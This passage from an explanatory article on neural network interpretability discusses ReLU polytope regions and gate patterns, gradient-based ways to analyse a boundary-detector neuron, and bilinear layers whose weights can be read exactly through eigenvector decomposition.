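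The same can happen in the two-neuron example with a competing output neuron that computes 1.5P. At (1, 0.5), this neuron outputs 0.75, which is higher than z at 0.5. Doubling the activations to (2, 1) opens the gate of Q, and z becomes the higher output, at 2 compared with 1.5.

This happens only because of the constant in Q. If Q were max(0, L + R), both boundaries would pass through (0, 0), scaling would never move a point across them, and every output would grow by the same factor. The effect of scaling on a network therefore depends on its biases, or on the constants that batch normalization adds. The original InceptionV1's answers might change at different scales than the PyTorch version's do, or change less often.

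Some people objected that the test was unfair because the scaled activations were far outside the range that photographs produce. Black and colleagues agreed, but argued that a theory based on directions should specify where that range ends. They predicted that the category would change where an activation crosses many boundaries.

To check, they scaled the activations of mixed3a and estimated the density of boundaries along the path. For the two photographs shown, the density peaked about halfway between the original activations and zero. Random directions had a similar peak, but an untrained network had none. Scaling the activations up crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the category changed often. They concluded that the evidence only partly supported the prediction and that boundaries marked at most the lower end of the valid range.

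The category can change within a single region, so counting boundaries doesn't detect every change. Within a region, each category's score is a straight-line function of the scale s, and two straight lines can intersect. If the scores are 3 + s for cougar and 1 + 2s for cheetah, cougar wins by 4 to 3 at s = 1 and cheetah wins by 7 to 6 at s = 3.

### Grouping inputs by their gates

Each region has a gate pattern, a list with a 1 for every open gate and a 0 for every closed gate. If the regions are meaningful, images with similar patterns should have similar content.

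Black and colleagues looked for such groups with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds clusters of nearby points. In InceptionV1, they clustered the activations at one position in the first branch of mixed4c. Most clusters appeared to have a single meaning, such as a particular type of animal. They then clustered gate patterns, measuring distance by the number of gates that differed. The published examples of these clusters come from the smallest GPT-2 model, and one contains both "http" and "https". Gate patterns omit how strong the activations are, but a long pattern still restricts the activations to a small region, so it preserves much of that information.

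He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, had already measured how much gate patterns reveal about an image's category. They trained five convolutional networks on handwritten digits, then classified the digits by gate pattern alone. Matching each pattern to its nearest neighbours gave accuracies between 98.6% and 99.5%. A clustering method did about as well for four of the networks but reached only 69.9% for the fifth. Gate patterns clearly contain information about the category, but so do the activations of any good classifier, so this result doesn't show that regions are a better unit than directions.

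A more direct comparison favoured directions. Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization to find directions in the activations, then compared them with the clusters of gate patterns. The directions seemed to have largely one meaning each, in both GPT-2 and InceptionV1. Under a strong version of their theory, even these directions would have crossed many boundaries and might have changed meaning along the way. They judged this by inspecting examples, so it isn't a precise measurement.

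They also concede that directions were enough for Cammarata and colleagues to rebuild the curve circuit by hand, and call the approach "at least a substantial piece of the interpretability puzzle". They add that the original network lost little performance when the hand-coded detectors replaced the natural ones, but they give no figures and don't describe the test. The success on drawn curves would make sense if those curves opened mostly the same gates, because one set of weights would then apply to most of them.

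### Boundaries between categories

In the same study, researchers tested whether more boundaries separate images of different categories than images of the same category. They divided the number of gates that differed between two images by the distance between their activations. This corrects for distance, because activations tend to be farther apart for images of different categories, and a longer line between activations crosses more boundaries. For example, if two dog images differ in 300 gates at a distance of 10, and a dog image and a cup image differ in 640 gates at a distance of 20, the densities are 30 and 32 gates per unit of distance.

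The density was higher between categories than within them. The difference was small but statistically very clear (t = −14.7, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), though such a low p-value mainly reflects the large number of pairs. The paper's chart starts its axis at 80% to make the difference visible. An untrained network didn't show the same pattern, so training produced it, and the difference grew in layers closer to the output.

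In a related test, they moved gradually from one image's activations to another's and estimated the density at each step. On one path that passed through several categories, the density was highest where the predicted category changed most, but they describe this trend as relatively weak.

The gate patterns in the gradual test may also differ between categories simply because the network has learned to classify objects. The patterns included every layer up to the output, and late neurons respond to particular kinds of object, so a dog and a cup would differ in the late layers' gates in any network that had learned to tell them apart. Repeating the comparison with only the next layer's gates would show whether boundaries separate categories before the network has mostly finished classifying the image.

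### The number of regions

Even if regions are meaningful, there are far too many for a person to read one by one. The bottleneck before a single neuron in mixed3b's 5×5 branch has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible patterns. Photographs produce almost none of these, but ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs, with 784 positions each, could still produce up to about 940 million.

The regions are fairly simple. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, counted the regions' faces and found relatively few, both before and after training. Earlier work had shown that networks also form far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum.

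Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) report in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* that listing every region is still generally infeasible, even for small networks. Their method starts from the region that contains one input and visits neighbouring regions by flipping gates until it reaches one where the network makes a different decision. The method can explain one decision exactly, but it doesn't describe the whole network.

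He and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that almost every region in well-trained networks contained at most one training image. Explaining a region would therefore usually mean explaining a single image. The regions seem to be smallest where the data are. When they gave small networks random images instead, the number of occupied regions was less than a fifth of the number of images.

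A usable description would therefore have to merge polytopes. Black and colleagues suggest working with groups of similar gate patterns, but they don't yet know how to break such a group down into separate features. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) later found stable regions in language models, which they describe in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. Small changes in activations barely affect the output within a region, but the output changes sharply at its edges. These regions appear to be much larger than polytopes, which suggests that many polytope boundaries can be ignored, and similar prompts tend to fall into the same region. If InceptionV1 has similar stable regions, one set of weights might work for a whole group of polytopes.

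### Three gradients for a boundary detector

*Visualizing Weights* names three ways to study connections that depend on the image but defers them to a future article, which never appeared. The boundary detector whose expanded weights cancel shows how the three methods differ. In simplified form, the detector uses two ReLUs to compute |L − R|, and the expanded weights of L and R are both 0.

One option is to find the largest and smallest gradients that any image can produce between two neurons. For L, the largest is 1, which occurs whenever L is greater than R, and the smallest is −1. These values show that fine texture on the left can strongly excite or inhibit the detector, which can't be seen from the expanded weight of 0. They don't show when each happens or how often.

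The largest gradient is also hard to find in a real network. Feature visualization follows a slope, but the gradient is constant within a region, so there is no slope to follow. A researcher would have to search through many images or temporarily replace the ReLUs with a smooth function. An artificial image found this way might open a combination of gates that no photograph opens.

A second option is to compute the gradient for a particular image. If L is 3 and R is 1, the gradient is 1 for L and −1 for R. These values are exact for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones. Removing all the texture on the left reduces the output from 2 to 1, but the gradient predicts a drop of 3 because it doesn't account for the boundary at L = 1. The mirror image would reverse both signs, so anyone who looked only at the first image would misunderstand half of what the detector does.

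The third option is to compute the gradient for many images and look for recurring patterns. One-sided non-negative matrix factorization, which the circuits researchers used on weights, would suit this. It would approximate the gradients as:

G(image, input) ≈ Σ_f H_f(image) · S_f(input)

H_f says how strongly case f applies to an image, and S_f lists the gradients of the inputs in that case.

| Image | L | R | Gradient of L | Gradient of R | Case 1 | Case 2 |
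|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0 | | |

The cases (1, −1) for finer texture on the left and (−1, 1) for finer texture on the right reproduce the gradients exactly. The researcher doesn't need to know about the high-low frequency detectors in between, which is an advantage over splitting the expanded weights by hand.

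Averaging the gradients instead would give 0 for both inputs, as the expanded weights do. Multiplying each gradient by the input's activation before averaging gives 1.25 for both, because each input is larger in the images where it excites the detector. Rajaram and colleagues' automated search used a score of this kind, so it would probably find these inputs. But a single positive score would not show that each input sometimes inhibits the detector.

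Factoring can also miss cases. The researcher has to choose how many to include, and a case that occurs in one image in 1,000 contributes so little to the error that the factorization may leave it out. If every image had finer texture on the left, the second case wouldn't appear at all.

Per-image and factored gradients include the gates, but conclusions drawn from them are only as general as the images used. A diagram of weights can reveal that a neuron would respond to something nobody has yet shown it. The largest achievable gradient keeps some of this advantage because it doesn't depend on a dataset.

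### Bilinear layers

Another solution is to train a network without gates. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, where each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the same inputs:

g(x) = (w · x)(v · x)

A bilinear boundary detector could use L − R for both sums. Its output is then:

(L − R)² = L² − 2LR + R²

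The coefficients are fixed numbers that describe the neuron exactly for every image. They form a small table called an interaction matrix:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | −1 |
| R | −1 | 1 |

The effect of L still depends on the image. A small increase in L raises the output if L is greater than R and lowers it if L is smaller. But the matrix includes this dependence as the negative entry for L and R together, so any cancellation is visible in the matrix.

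With many inputs, the matrix is too large to read directly. Pearce and colleagues therefore chose an output direction u, such as the score for one digit, and broke up its matrix Q into eigenvectors, which are patterns in the inputs that don't interact with each other:

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

Each eigenvector e_i has an eigenvalue λ_i that sets its importance and sign. For the boundary detector, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 2, and its eigenvector is (1, −1)/√2, so the neuron compares the two sides. The comparison is squared, so it doesn't matter which side has the finer texture.

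They tested the method on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The digit network had a single bilinear layer and about 930,000 weights. Versions trained with different amounts of noise classified 97.2% to 98.1% of test images correctly. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detected the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the lower part.

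These readings passed several checks. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. In another check, a bilinear network was trained on a puzzle whose correct answer depended on an image's similarity to one hidden picture of a "1", or to its negative. One eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector showed the hidden picture. This is better evidence than a pattern that merely looks sensible, because the hidden picture was known in advance.

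Pearce and colleagues also used the weights to find a flaw in a network trained without added noise. Some of its eigenvectors were concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image, which digits rarely reach. The researchers built a pattern from the weights, without needing test images, and used it to alter only those pixels. The network misclassified more images with this pattern than with a randomly shuffled version of it.

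Bilinear layers seem to reduce performance only modestly. In small language models, they reached practically the same error as SwiGLU, a common alternative, after equal training time. With equal training data, SwiGLU had a slightly lower error, 1.321 against 1.337.

However, this exact analysis requires someone to choose meaningful output directions. The ten digits provide these directions in a network with one bilinear layer, but in deeper language models Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, which need a dataset. Eigenvectors must also be at right angles to each other, which may not be true of real features. Stacking layers also complicates the formula, since two bilinear layers multiply up to four inputs together and three multiply up to eight.

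Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) extended the method to convolutions in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*. The eigenvectors become "eigenfilters", which have one weight per position and input channel. They trained convolutional networks to play four simple video games, and the bilinear networks did about as well as those with ReLUs.

In the maze game, keeping the top two eigenfilters for every channel preserved the agent's full performance. This was guaranteed, because each channel's matrix is built from two filters and so has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. With only one eigenfilter per channel, which can lose information, the agent still solved the mazes but made some wrong moves.

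They also looked for the part of the network that detects the cheese the agent is trying to reach. They trained a linear probe on 2,000 mazes with cheese at a certain position and 2,000 without, then traced the probe's main direction back through the weights of the preceding layer. The top positive eigenfilter responded most strongly at the cheese, and the top negative one suppressed other patterns. The probe's main direction accounted for only 30% of the variance in its weights, so the eigenfilters explain part of how the network detects cheese.

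Each bilinear convolution in the maze network can be analyzed exactly on its own, but the network still used max pooling, so connections across a pooling step depend on the image. A bilinear version of InceptionV1 would have the same problem unless its designers also replaced max pooling, for example with average pooling. It would also be a new network with its own weights. If it learned curve detectors, researchers could compare the detectors' exact interaction matrices with the circuit read from InceptionV1, but neither of these studies trained a network on ImageNet.
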